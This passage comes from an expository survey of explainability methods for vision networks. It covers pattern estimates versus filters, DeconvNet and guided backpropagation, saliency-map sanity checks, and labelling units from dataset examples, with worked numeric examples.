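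For a linear unit, the filter and the pattern point the same way if there is no structured distractor. Noise that varies equally and independently in every pixel has no particular direction for a filter to cancel, so the shortest filter with the right scale lies along the pattern. The filter and pattern also point the same way if the distractor is orthogonal to the signal, as in the last row of the table. Photographs are unlikely to meet either condition exactly, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Experiments are needed to measure how far the two directions differ in a trained network.

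### Scoring patterns in a trained network

Nobody knows the true signal for a neuron in a trained network, so Kindermans and colleagues devised a way to score an estimate without it. If *S*(*x*) is the estimated signal in an input, then *x* − *S*(*x*) should contain no trace of the neuron's output *y*. Their measure is

ρ(*S*) = 1 − maxᵥ corr(*y*, *v*·(*x* − *S*(*x*))),

where *v* is the set of weights that best recovers the output from what is left. A score of 1 means that no weighted sum of the remainder correlates with the output, and a score of 0 means that one of them recovers it perfectly.

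In the lamp example, suppose the lamp and the lighting have equal variance. An estimate along the filter, (0.5*y*, −0.5*y*), leaves 0.5*y* + *ε* in both pixels. This remainder has a correlation of 0.45 with *y*, so the score is 0.55. An estimate along the pattern, (*y*, 0), leaves only *ε* in each pixel and scores 1.

Kindermans and colleagues applied the measure to VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. They analyzed each neuron separately and treated the activations of the layer below as its input, so the gradient in this test is the neuron's weight vector. They fitted the patterns on half of the training images and *v* on the other half, then computed the scores on 50,000 held-out images.

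Estimates along random directions removed almost none of the information about the output. Estimates along the gradient removed some of it in the first layer, but little more than random ones in higher layers. The fitted patterns removed far more in every layer. This is unsurprising, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them to maximise this measure. The gradient's closeness to the random directions is more informative, because the gradient would have scored about as well as the patterns if distractors had been weak or orthogonal to the signal.

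*Learning Explanations from Language Data* (2018) points out that an estimate can contain a large amount of distractor and still score highly on this measure. In the lamp example, the estimate (*y* + 2*ε*, 2*ε*) leaves a remainder of (−*ε*, −*ε*) and scores a perfect 1. The paper proposes an amended measure that also accounts for noise in the estimated signal. The flaw in the original measure does not undermine the comparison on VGG-16. The random, gradient and pattern estimates are all multiples of the neuron's output, so none of them could score well by including a distractor that varies independently of that output.

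In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) studied directions in a layer's activations that represent a concept, such as a timestamp they had pasted onto photographs of skin lesions. They had something closer to a known answer because they could compare the activations for the same image with and without the concept to find its true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and on all three datasets with artificial concepts, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the weights of a trained linear classifier were. The classifier's weights, which act as a filter, were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

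### Rectifiers and whole networks

A rectifier complicates the estimate, because the filter then only has to cancel the distractors in inputs that switch the neuron on. Inputs that leave it off may contain quite different ones. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate two patterns, *a*₊ for inputs with *w*·*x* > 0 and *a*₋ for the rest. With E₊ for an average over the inputs that switch the neuron on and E for an average over all inputs, the first is

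*a*₊ = (E₊[*xy*] − E₊[*x*]E[*y*]) / (*w*·E₊[*xy*] − *w*·E₊[*x*]E[*y*]).

The numerator corresponds to cov[*x*, *y*], and the denominator sets the scale so that *w*·*a*₊ = 1. In the convolutional layers of VGG-16, the two-part estimate scored about the same as the single pattern in all but one layer. It was clearly better in the fully connected layers.

Kindermans and colleagues built two methods on these estimates. *PatternNet* runs the ordinary backward pass but replaces each neuron's weights with its pattern, to produce a picture of the estimated signal in a given image. They meant it to improve on DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, which alter the backward pass only at the rectifiers. *PatternAttribution* replaces the weights with the products of matching entries of *w* and *a*₊, to produce a heat map. For the lamp unit these products are (1, 0), so the method attributes the output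 entirely to the left pixel. For the image (2.5, 2), integrated gradients with the average image, (0, 0), as its baseline would assign 2.5 to the left pixel and −2 to the right, and these values mostly reflect the lighting.

To test the heat maps, they divided each photograph into patches of 9×9 pixels and replaced each patch with its average colour, starting with those the map rated highest. A better map should make the network's confidence in its original answer fall faster. PatternAttribution with the two-part estimate made it fall fastest, by a large margin. With the single pattern, it did worse than a map based on the filter and better only than a random order. So an estimate that is better than the gradient for individual neurons can still give a worse map of the whole image.

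This test also bears more on the first sense of "detects" than on the second. In the lamp example, replacing the right pixel with its average changes the output from *y* to *y* + *ε*, so the lighting affects the output again. The pixel contains no signal, but removing it makes the output less accurate. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues object to degradation tests in general for this reason. PatternAttribution's win is good evidence that its maps find regions the network depends on, but weaker evidence that they show what the network's units track.

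### Objections to the pattern estimates

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, made the most serious criticism of PatternNet. Multiplying a filter by the covariance table Σ is one step of power iteration, a standard procedure for finding the direction in which data vary most. Each pattern is therefore biased towards that direction, whatever the filter. When PatternNet multiplies the patterns of many layers together, this bias accumulates until almost any starting point at the top of the network leads to the same picture at the bottom.

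Sixt and colleagues confirmed this on VGG-16 and another ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50. They started backward passes from pairs of random vectors and found that PatternNet and PatternAttribution made the two vectors in each pair point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The ordinary gradient does not converge this way. Sixt and colleagues concede that some convergence may be desirable for PatternNet, since it is meant to recover a signal direction. But a saliency map that hardly depends on the starting unit cannot show what distinguishes that unit from its neighbours.

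The pattern formula can also mislead for a single unit. If the lamp unit's filter is slightly off at (1, −0.9), and the lighting has ten times the variance of the lamp, the output is *y* + 0.1*ε*, and about 91% of its variance still comes from the lamp. Yet the formula gives the pattern (1.8, 0.9), in which the right pixel is half as strong as the left even though it contains no lamp signal. Haufe and colleagues had already warned that how good a pattern is depends on how well the filter extracts the signal.

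Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested PatternNet and PatternAttribution on artificial images where they knew which pixels mattered. Each image contained one or two shapes made of four blocks on a noisy background, and the networks had to classify the images by their shapes. The methods did well on a linear version of the task but generalised poorly to most of the non-linear ones. The methods did worse when the shapes moved and rotated than when the shapes stayed in place. This is a weakness for studying convolutional units, which apply the same filter at every position.

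Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) replied in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* with PatternLocal, a method that drops the layer-by-layer product. It approximates the whole network near one image with a linear function, then estimates a pattern for that function from training images, giving more weight to those that resemble the image.

The PatternLocal paper illustrates this with three inputs, *s*₁ + *d*, *s*₂ − *d* and *d*, and a classifier whose answer depends on the sign of *s*₁*s*₂. At a point where *s*₁ = 2 and *s*₂ = 1, the gradient is proportional to (1, 2, 1), so it gives the third input as much weight as the first, even though the third contains only the distractor *d*. PatternLocal gives (1, 2, 0). In the paper's tests, it also outperformed the other methods on the non-linear *XAI-TRIS* tasks.

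PatternLocal needs enough training images near the one being explained, and it usually has to merge pixels into larger regions to make the estimate stable. It also describes the network's behaviour only around that image, so a unit that responds to different patterns in different images would need a separate estimate for each pattern.

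## Backward projections that look like the detected pattern

The plain gradient of a unit high in a network usually looks like speckle. Two methods from 2013 and 2014 change one step of the backward pass and produce much clearer pictures, with recognizable details such as a dog's face or blades of grass. Later experiments traced most of this clarity to the input photograph, so the pictures may not show the pattern the unit detects, even though they look as if they do.

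### Running the network in reverse

Zeiler and Fergus called their method a deconvolutional network, or *DeconvNet*. They wrote that it shows "what input pattern originally caused a given activation". It works like this:

1. Run a photograph through the network and note which position won each max-pooling window. Zeiler and Fergus call these notes *switches*.
2. In the layer of interest, keep one activation and set all the others to zero.
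3. Unpool: put each value back at the position that won the window, with zeros elsewhere.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Filter: apply the transposed filters, which turns values for channels into values for the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 down to the pixels.

Steps 3 and 5 are the same as in the ordinary backward pass, but step 4 is different. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that since activations after a rectifier are never negative, a reconstruction of them should not be negative either.

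They made these pictures from the nine photographs that activated each channel most strongly. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections all highlighted the grass in the background. The method also helped them improve an earlier classifier. Projections from its second layer contained artefacts, so they shrank the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and moved them two pixels at a time instead of four, and accuracy rose.

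Zeiler and Fergus checked the projections against their occlusion test. Covering the region that appeared in a projection sharply reduced the channel's activation. This is good evidence that the projection comes from the right place in the photograph, but it does not test whether the shapes in it are what the channel detects. Zeiler and Fergus also noted that the switches are specific to one photograph, so the projection resembles a small piece of that photograph.

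Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) encountered this dependence in *Striving for Simplicity*, when they built a network with no pooling layers, and so no switches. DeconvNet gave clear pictures for the three lowest layers but nothing recognisable for higher ones. They suggested that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, which a backward pass can reconstruct from the weights alone, while a higher unit responds to many variants and has no single best image. They argued that the method has to use information from a particular photograph to produce a sensible picture of a higher unit.

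Their solution, *guided backpropagation*, combines DeconvNet's rule for rectifiers with the ordinary one. If *y* is the sum that entered a rectifier on the forward pass and *g* is the signal that reaches it from above on the way back, the three rules are:

- **Gradient:** pass *g* if *y* > 0, otherwise pass 0.
- **DeconvNet:** pass *g* if *g* > 0, otherwise pass 0.
- **Guided backpropagation:** pass *g* if both *y* > 0 and *g* > 0, otherwise pass 0.

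For example, suppose the input is an image of two pixels with the values (2, 0), where 0 is average brightness, and the first layer has four units. A second-layer unit combines their outputs with the weights 3, −1, 2 and −2, which are also the signals it sends back.

| First-layer filter | Forward sum *y* | Signal from above *g* | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
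| (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each filter by the signal that gets through and adding the results gives (2, 4) for the gradient, (1, 5) for DeconvNet and (3, 3) for guided backpropagation. Only the first is a derivative, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged when they described the other two as an "imputed version" of the gradient. They dropped negative signals because these come from neurons that lower the chosen unit's activation. This makes the picture cleaner but removes the evidence of what lowers that activation.

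The guided picture is also the closest of the three to the image in direction. In a network like this one, whose first-layer units have no thresholds, every filter that guided backpropagation keeps has a positive product with the image. The method only adds these filters, so the result also has a positive product with the image, whatever the weights of the chosen unit.

### Swapping the unit

A backward picture depends on both the chosen unit and the *forward-pass record*, the information the method reuses from the photograph's forward pass. The gradient and guided backpropagation reuse which rectifiers were on and which positions held the maximum in pooling. DeconvNet reuses only the pooling positions. *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) points out that the unit's effect on the picture is easy to confuse with the record's when researchers choose the photograph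 because it excites the unit. Such a photograph already provides information about the unit before any projection.

To separate them, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the record fixed and changed the unit. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012 with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They then ran separate backward passes from the most active unit, a random other unit, and a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. They did this for the last pooling layer and for the class scores, using DeconvNet, the plain gradient, and their own method, which is essentially guided backpropagation.

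The pictures barely changed, and those from the class scores changed least. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the record mostly determines such pictures and that they "provide poor direct characterizations of neurons", particularly deep ones. They judged the similarity by eye.

Their other experiments help explain how a record without activation strengths can produce such a detailed picture. They trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from the first network's output, with various parts of the record as extra input. Adding the pooling positions gave a 36% lower error than adding which rectifiers were on, and adding both reduced the error by a further 15%. They compared the record to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Randomising the strengths of the waves while keeping their positions leaves the edges of the image recognisable.

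The gradient and the guided-style method also picked out the main object in a photograph whichever unit Mahendran and Vedaldi started from, so a map can be good at finding objects and still reveal little about the unit it is supposed to describe. They used the maps to segment objects in 4,276 photographs, passing them to a standard segmentation program as in the 2013 localisation contest. More than half of the object categories were missing from AlexNet's training set. The resulting segments overlapped the true outlines by an average of 57.1% for the gradient, 55.6% for the guided-style method and 48.3% for DeconvNet, compared with 46.3% when a fixed blob replaced the map.

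Activation maximisation also follows the gradient but, according to Mahendran and Vedaldi, avoids this problem for two reasons. It starts from random noise, so the initial record does not come from a photograph that someone selected for the unit. It also reruns the forward pass after every change to the image, so the record drifts away from its starting point, whereas a backward projection uses the photograph's record throughout.

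### Why the photograph comes back

The swap test shows that the photograph dominates but not why. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained this in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* by analysing an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a rectifier and a fully connected layer that produces class scores. All its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation from any class score approximately returns the input image. The plain gradient and DeconvNet return random noise.

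The four filters in the table show how the proof works. Suppose that the network has many copies of each filter, connected to a class score by random weights.

- Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, and those that remain have about the same average for each kind of filter. It also discards the filters that were off. For the patch (2, 0), that leaves (1, 1) and (1, −1) in equal amounts. Their second entries cancel, and the sum points along (1, 0), the direction of the patch.
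- The gradient keeps the same two filters, but with positive and negative weights that cancel on average. Only a random remainder is left.
- DeconvNet discards the negative weights but keeps all four filters, which add up to (0, 0), so it also leaves only a random remainder.

Random filters point in every direction equally often, so their components perpendicular to the patch cancel for any patch. The class has no effect because its weights contribute only their average size. However, the average of the filters has the same length for every patch, so faint patches should appear in the projection about as strongly as bright ones.

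The argument holds only if there are enough filters for the averages to settle. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3×3 pixels and three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. The filters must also be small, because a short list of weights has few directions to average over. When Nie and colleagues replaced the convolution with a fully connected layer, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture of a 64×64 image than a convolutional layer with 64 filters did.

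Max pooling changes the result for DeconvNet. A unit that is off outputs zero and seldom wins a pooling window, so the switches send the backward signal mostly to units that were on. DeconvNet's own rule does not select for these units. When Nie and colleagues added pooling to their random network, DeconvNet produced a recognisable cat instead of noise.

The theory is less rigorous for trained networks, whose weights are not random. Nie and colleagues argue that trained convolutional layers filter out some image patches. First-layer filters respond to edges, for example, so patches without edges drop out. They argue that different class scores then receive much the same filtered image, partly because the units in the first fully connected layer have similar weight distributions. They support that last step with the weights of only two units.

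Their experiments on trained networks are more convincing. For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose two classes at random and measured the distance between the pictures each method produced for those classes from VGG-16. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient picture changed a great deal, while the other two hardly changed.

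In a third experiment, to find which layers filter out the background, Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the layers above random. The guided backpropagation image lost more of the background as they added trained convolutional layers. Once all the convolutional layers were trained, it made almost no difference whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. A guided backpropagation image from a trained network therefore contains something the network has learned, but very different units above the convolutional layers have it in common.

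### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this kind of comparison into a general test. They reasoned that if a map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced the weights of an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, with random ones, working down from the class scores in 17 stages, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others trained. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

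The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM did not. Adebayo and colleagues noted that guided backpropagation's pictures closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the map after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when signs were included, the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the lasting resemblance to the method's last step, which multiplies by the pixel values. Multiplying a photograph by random numbers leaves it visible, especially if much of it is black.

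Another test used a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a properly trained network, but its guided pictures still marked most of a digit's strokes and would look plausible to someone who did not know the labels had been shuffled.

Sixt and colleagues later confirmed a bug in the code behind these results that had kept the guided pictures identical even after the early layers were randomised. In their own version of the test, the pictures stay the same when only the last layer is random, so the main finding holds for the later layers, which guided backpropagation ignores, but not for the whole network. This agrees with Nie and colleagues, who got a blurry guided picture from VGG-16 when they randomised just its first layer. It also casts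 doubt on one of the most striking examples in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a pair of nearly indistinguishable guided pictures of an X-ray, one from a trained network and one from a network with entirely random weights.

Sixt and colleagues found that several other methods that replace the gradient with a different rule also produce maps that are independent of later layers. These include DeconvNet, PatternAttribution and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class score among the units below it, layer by layer. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Methods that failed the randomisation test scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

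Many of these rules pass back only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying by one table of non-negative numbers after another. Sixt and colleagues proved that under mild conditions, such a product pushes every starting point towards the same direction, much as PatternNet does. With the table

| | |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |

the starting points (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (2, 1) and (1, 2), then (5, 4) and (4, 5), then (14, 13) and (13, 14). They begin at right angles, and after three steps their cosine similarity is 0.997. DeepLIFT, the only modified method that passed, lets positive and negative contributions affect each other on the way down. The proof does not cover guided backpropagation, because its backward pass is not a fixed series of multiplications, and Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues for that case.

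### Does the plain gradient depend on the unit?

Papers in this literature agree about guided backpropagation but disagree about the plain gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi included the plain gradient in their swap test and found that its pictures hardly changed. Nie and colleagues found that the plain gradient changes greatly from class to class. They cite Mahendran and Vedaldi as having observed this earlier, although the result of the swap test was the opposite.

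| | Mahendran and Vedaldi | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AlexNet, 8 layers with weights | VGG-16, 16 layers with weights |
| Chosen units | Last pooling layer and class scores | Class scores |
| Alternatives | Another unit, or a positive mixture of all units | Other classes, chosen at random |
| Comparison | By eye | By eye, and by distance over 10,000 images |
| Display | Signed values squeezed through an S-shaped curve | Each map rescaled |

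Both papers tested class scores, so the choice of layer cannot explain their disagreement. The difference in networks might explain it, since VGG-16 is deeper than AlexNet and lacks its normalisation layers, but neither paper isolates the effect of that difference.

The method of comparison seems a more likely explanation. A gradient picture is speckle that is stronger in some parts of the image than in others. A viewer notices where the speckle is strong, while a distance measure compares two pictures pixel by pixel. The maps (3, −2, 0, 0) and (−3, 2, 0, 0) are as far apart as two maps of their magnitude can be, but both are nonzero only in the first two pixels. If two units produce speckle in the same places but with different details, their pictures will look alike and still be far apart by the measure Nie and colleagues used.

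This reconciliation is an inference that neither paper tests. It is consistent with Adebayo and colleagues' results for integrated gradients, in which the ranking by absolute value survived randomisation and the signed ranking did not, although multiplying by the pixel values contributes to that result. A direct test would compare the gradients of pairs of units in both networks, with and without signs. If the inference is right, the record largely determines where a gradient picture is strong, and the unit determines the finer detail. That would limit what saliency maps in the narrow sense can show about the unit, because they leave out the signs.

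### Replies to the randomisation tests

The randomisation tests assume that the correct map for a trained network differs from the map for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this may be false for the usual datasets. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network's map could mark it. Similar maps for the trained and random networks would then reflect the task and not a fault in the method. ImageNet photographs, which often have one object in the centre, could have the same problem.

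Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map is known and a random network should get it wrong. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. In another, they placed two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group of five categories. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation marked only the relevant object, while maps from a random network marked both objects. They showed this with example images and gave no similarity score.

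These experiments show that guided pictures can depend on what a network has learned, which fits the idea of a sieve. Training on the espresso task would teach the convolutional layers to suppress baboons. But Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi compared different units in the same network. A method could pass the first comparison and fail the second, and it needs to pass the second to show what a particular unit detects.

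*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation tests and again found that methods that leave the gradient unmodified produce different maps when the weights are randomised. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that methods that modify the gradient fail these tests, but interprets their maps as showing the information in the input that the network uses for its decision, not the importance of each pixel. That could explain why such maps have helped researchers detect spurious correlations in training data. The maps still do not show what individual units detect, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails sanity checks.

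The plain gradient passes these tests, but passing means only that the map changes when the weights do. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) compared the gradient's size on the digit and on the background in images of handwritten digits, using an ordinary network with two convolutional layers. Before training, the gradient was on average about 12 times as large per pixel on the digit as off it. After training, the ratio was about 3.

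An untrained network has not learned what a digit is, so the digit must stand out in its backward projection because of the image and the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a network with one convolutional layer, a rectifier and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby rectifiers are on. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even random filters produce a gradient map with visible edges. Cohen and Gilmore used a smooth activation function instead of a rectifier, but its slope also varies with the local input, so the cause may be similar. The gradient maps from Nie and colleagues' random networks had no visible trace of the cat, so the effect may be strongest for simple shapes on a plain background.

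Cohen and Gilmore also checked whether the trained network relied on the digit's pixels, where its gradient was larger. Replacing those pixels with random noise reduced its accuracy to 74.4%. Replacing the same number of background pixels, where the gradient was about a third as large, reduced it to 67.0%. The networks were small and the images simple, so the numbers may not carry over to photographs. The results still show that a map can closely match the object even when the network has learned nothing or depends at least as much on the background.

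## Combining saliency maps across many images

A saliency map describes a unit at one image, so the best case for saliency maps relies on combining many of them. A researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network, keeps those that activate a unit most strongly, marks the responsible part of each, and looks for what the marked parts have in common. These photographs, or the patches cut from them, are the unit's *dataset examples*. They can rule out explanations that a single map leaves open. For example, if a unit's maps mark long hair that is blond in some examples and black in others, the unit is unlikely to respond to hair colour.

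Zeiler and Fergus introduced an influential version of this procedure. For each channel they showed, they displayed nine image patches next to their DeconvNet projections. Differences among the nine patches show which variations the channel tolerates. The displays suggested that some channels in the third layer respond to mesh patterns and text, some in the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and some in the fifth to keyboards and dogs in varied poses.

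Zeiler and Fergus's best argument for showing saliency maps alongside example patches is the fifth-layer channel that responded to grass, because it was hard to tell from the patches alone what they had in common. However, they did not report their occlusion check for this channel.

### Matching a unit's regions to labelled concepts

In a nine-image display, a person has to spot the common element and might see one that is not there. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Their method has three steps:

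1. Record a channel's activations at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image, and keep the region above the threshold.
3. Compare these regions with the regions that carry each label.

If *M* is the channel's region in an image and *L* is the labelled region, the score is

IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|,

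where the sums run over the images. This "intersection over union" is the area the regions share, divided by the area they cover together. If a channel's regions cover 300 pixels, the regions labelled "lamp" cover 500, and 200 pixels are in both, the score is 200/600, or 0.33. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This is a low bar, since two regions of equal size reach it by sharing about 8% of their area. The number of detectors depends on the threshold, but Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of networks did not.

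This method needs no backward pass. A channel is a grid, so its activations already show roughly where in the image it responded.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 highlighted patches for each unit of a scene classifier and asked whether a given label described most of them. They counted only units that people could interpret. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the labels written by people but 37% of the automatic ones, because the Broden dataset has few labels for simple visual patterns.

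Bau and colleagues tested whether a search through so many labels would find a match for anything. They replaced the 256 channels of the fifth layer with random mixtures of them, which together carried the same information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, so the matches depend on the particular channels.

### Choosing examples by relevance

A saliency map for a class score merges the effects of many units. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) includes a map for a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, that marks the bird's black eye and red stripe but does not show whether colour or shape mattered. The paper's method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), makes a separate map for each internal channel.

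CRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation. If unit *j* has the share *R*ⱼ of the class score, it passes its input *i* the amount

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the input's activation times its weight, and *z*ⱼ is the sum of these products over all inputs. At a chosen layer, CRP sets the shares of all channels except the one of interest to zero, then continues down to the pixels.

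Suppose a "dog" score of 3 consists of 2 from a fur channel and 1 from an eye channel. To map the fur channel, CRP keeps the 2 and drops the 1. It then divides the 2 among the fur channel's inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to the channel's weighted sum of 4, they receive 1.5 and 0.5.

For the flicker, CRP located two channels at the head and others on the dotted feathers of the torso. Achtibat and colleagues looked at dataset examples and named these channels "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots". They acknowledge that a channel's maps and relevance values do not fully show what it encodes.

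They also choose the examples differently, taking the images in which a channel contributes most to a prediction instead of those that activate it most. The two choices can suggest different descriptions of the channel. Several channels of VGG-16 responded to a watermark in a photograph of a safe. The images that activated these channels most suggested that they detect white strokes, while the images in which they contributed most suggested written characters. But one of these channels also helped the network recognise spiders' webs, and pumas by their whiskers.

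"White strokes" therefore seems a better description of what activates that channel than "written characters", which describes one common use of it. Relevance depends on both the unit and the layers above it. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that all responded to buttons, but whose relevance differed between laptops and remote controls. Choosing examples by relevance helps show what the network does with a unit, but it can hide some of what the unit responds to.

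### What an unexpected image shares with the usual ones

A unit that usually responds to one category sometimes also responds to an image from outside it. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) studied why some objects activate regions of the macaque brain that respond more strongly to bodies than to objects.

They first modelled each recording site, which picks up several neurons at once. The model takes the activations of features in a convolutional network, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. For an object that activates the site strongly, they then find the body image with the most similar weighted features. Finally, they run a backward pass for each of the two images, giving feature *i* the weight

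βᵢ = *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / (‖*p*‖‖*q*‖),

where *p* and *q* are the lists of weighted features for the body and the object, and ‖*p*‖ is the length of *p* as a vector.

If *p* is (3, 0, 2) and *q* is (2, 4, 0), the weights are about 0.37, 0 and 0. Only the first feature is present in both images, so it alone determines the two maps. An ordinary gradient for the object could also mark pixels for the second feature, which the body lacks, or for the third, which the object lacks but which would raise the prediction if it appeared. Lappe and colleagues also scale each feature's gradient to the same length, so dissimilar pairs of images produce faint maps.

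When the models were fitted only to images of a computer-generated macaque in various poses, their predictions for objects still correlated significantly with the recordings at 93.7% of the sites in one region and 95.3% in the other. This is good evidence that bodies and objects activate these sites partly through the same features. The maps often paired elongated parts of objects with limbs or tails, and some paired compact objects with crouched bodies.

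The maps are less conclusive than the predictions because they describe the model, not the neurons. Lappe and colleagues showed maps for selected sites where the model predicted responses to objects well. They suggest showing the animals the highlighted fragments to test whether those parts are enough to activate the neurons.

### Naming units automatically

Several recent methods use a language model for the last step, finding what the examples share. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, which outlines the strongest regions of a unit's activation map and crops the photographs around them. One model captions the crops, and another condenses the captions into a name for the unit. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that places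 units in the same space as words, using a model such as CLIP that matches images with text. Users can label units automatically or search for them by concept.

Researchers now apply the same approach beyond convolutional networks. *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an external model to summarise the patches that most activate each unit extracted from a vision-language model. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a language model only captions of patches, each with an activation score from 0 to 10. One unit scored 5 for a patch of grass and 6 for a patch of cloudy sky. If the captions omit the property these patches share, the language model can only guess at it.

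### What the images contribute and what the map contributes

Most of these naming methods use the unit's activations to find the relevant patch of the image, without computing a gradient. Some work well without marking any part of the image. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) described neurons in two visual areas of the macaque brain, V1 and V4. It used a model of each neuron to find the 15 most and 15 least activating of 1.2 million photographs, then used a language model to describe each set. Images generated from the descriptions of the most activating photographs drove more than 96% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Randomly drawn photographs did this for 10% of the neurons.

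The choice of images probably also supplies much of the information in a nine-image display. Changing the unit changes which photographs appear, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that changing the unit while keeping the same photograph barely altered a DeconvNet picture. A useful control, which Zeiler and Fergus did not report, would be to keep the grass channel's nine photographs and make projections from a different channel. If these also highlighted the grass, the projections would mostly reflect the photographs and the network in general, and show little about the chosen channel.

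Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study in which participants judged whether a black border had influenced a classifier. The group that saw CRP maps with dataset examples did best, but no other group saw dataset examples, so the study cannot separate their effect from that of the maps. The CRP group correctly recognised an influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM and 53.7% and 49.7% for integrated gradients. Guessing would give 50%.

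A map probably adds most when the receptive field is large and contains several objects, as with the grass channel. It shows the viewer which part of each example to compare.

### Properties that always occur together

A collection of examples, however large, cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in it. Units A and B from the earlier three-pixel example, for instance, differ only in how they respond to the middle pixel. If that pixel is 0 in every image of a dataset, A and B have the same activation for every image. They therefore have the same dataset examples, and their saliency maps also match.

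In real photographs, too, a saliency map can't separate properties that occupy the same pixels. Grass is usually green and finely textured, so a map that marks grass marks both properties. *Network Dissection* automatically labeled one channel "crosswalk", while a person described it as "horizontal lines". Images of crosswalks fit both descriptions. Images with horizontal lines elsewhere, such as on a window blind, could help decide between them.

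Editing the images can separate some properties. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative model to remove a named concept from a photograph and measures how far the unit's activation falls. This could show whether a unit depends on a skier or on the surrounding snow. It is less useful for telling whether a unit depends on the greenness of grass or its texture, because removing the grass removes both.

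### Patterns that are rare or absent

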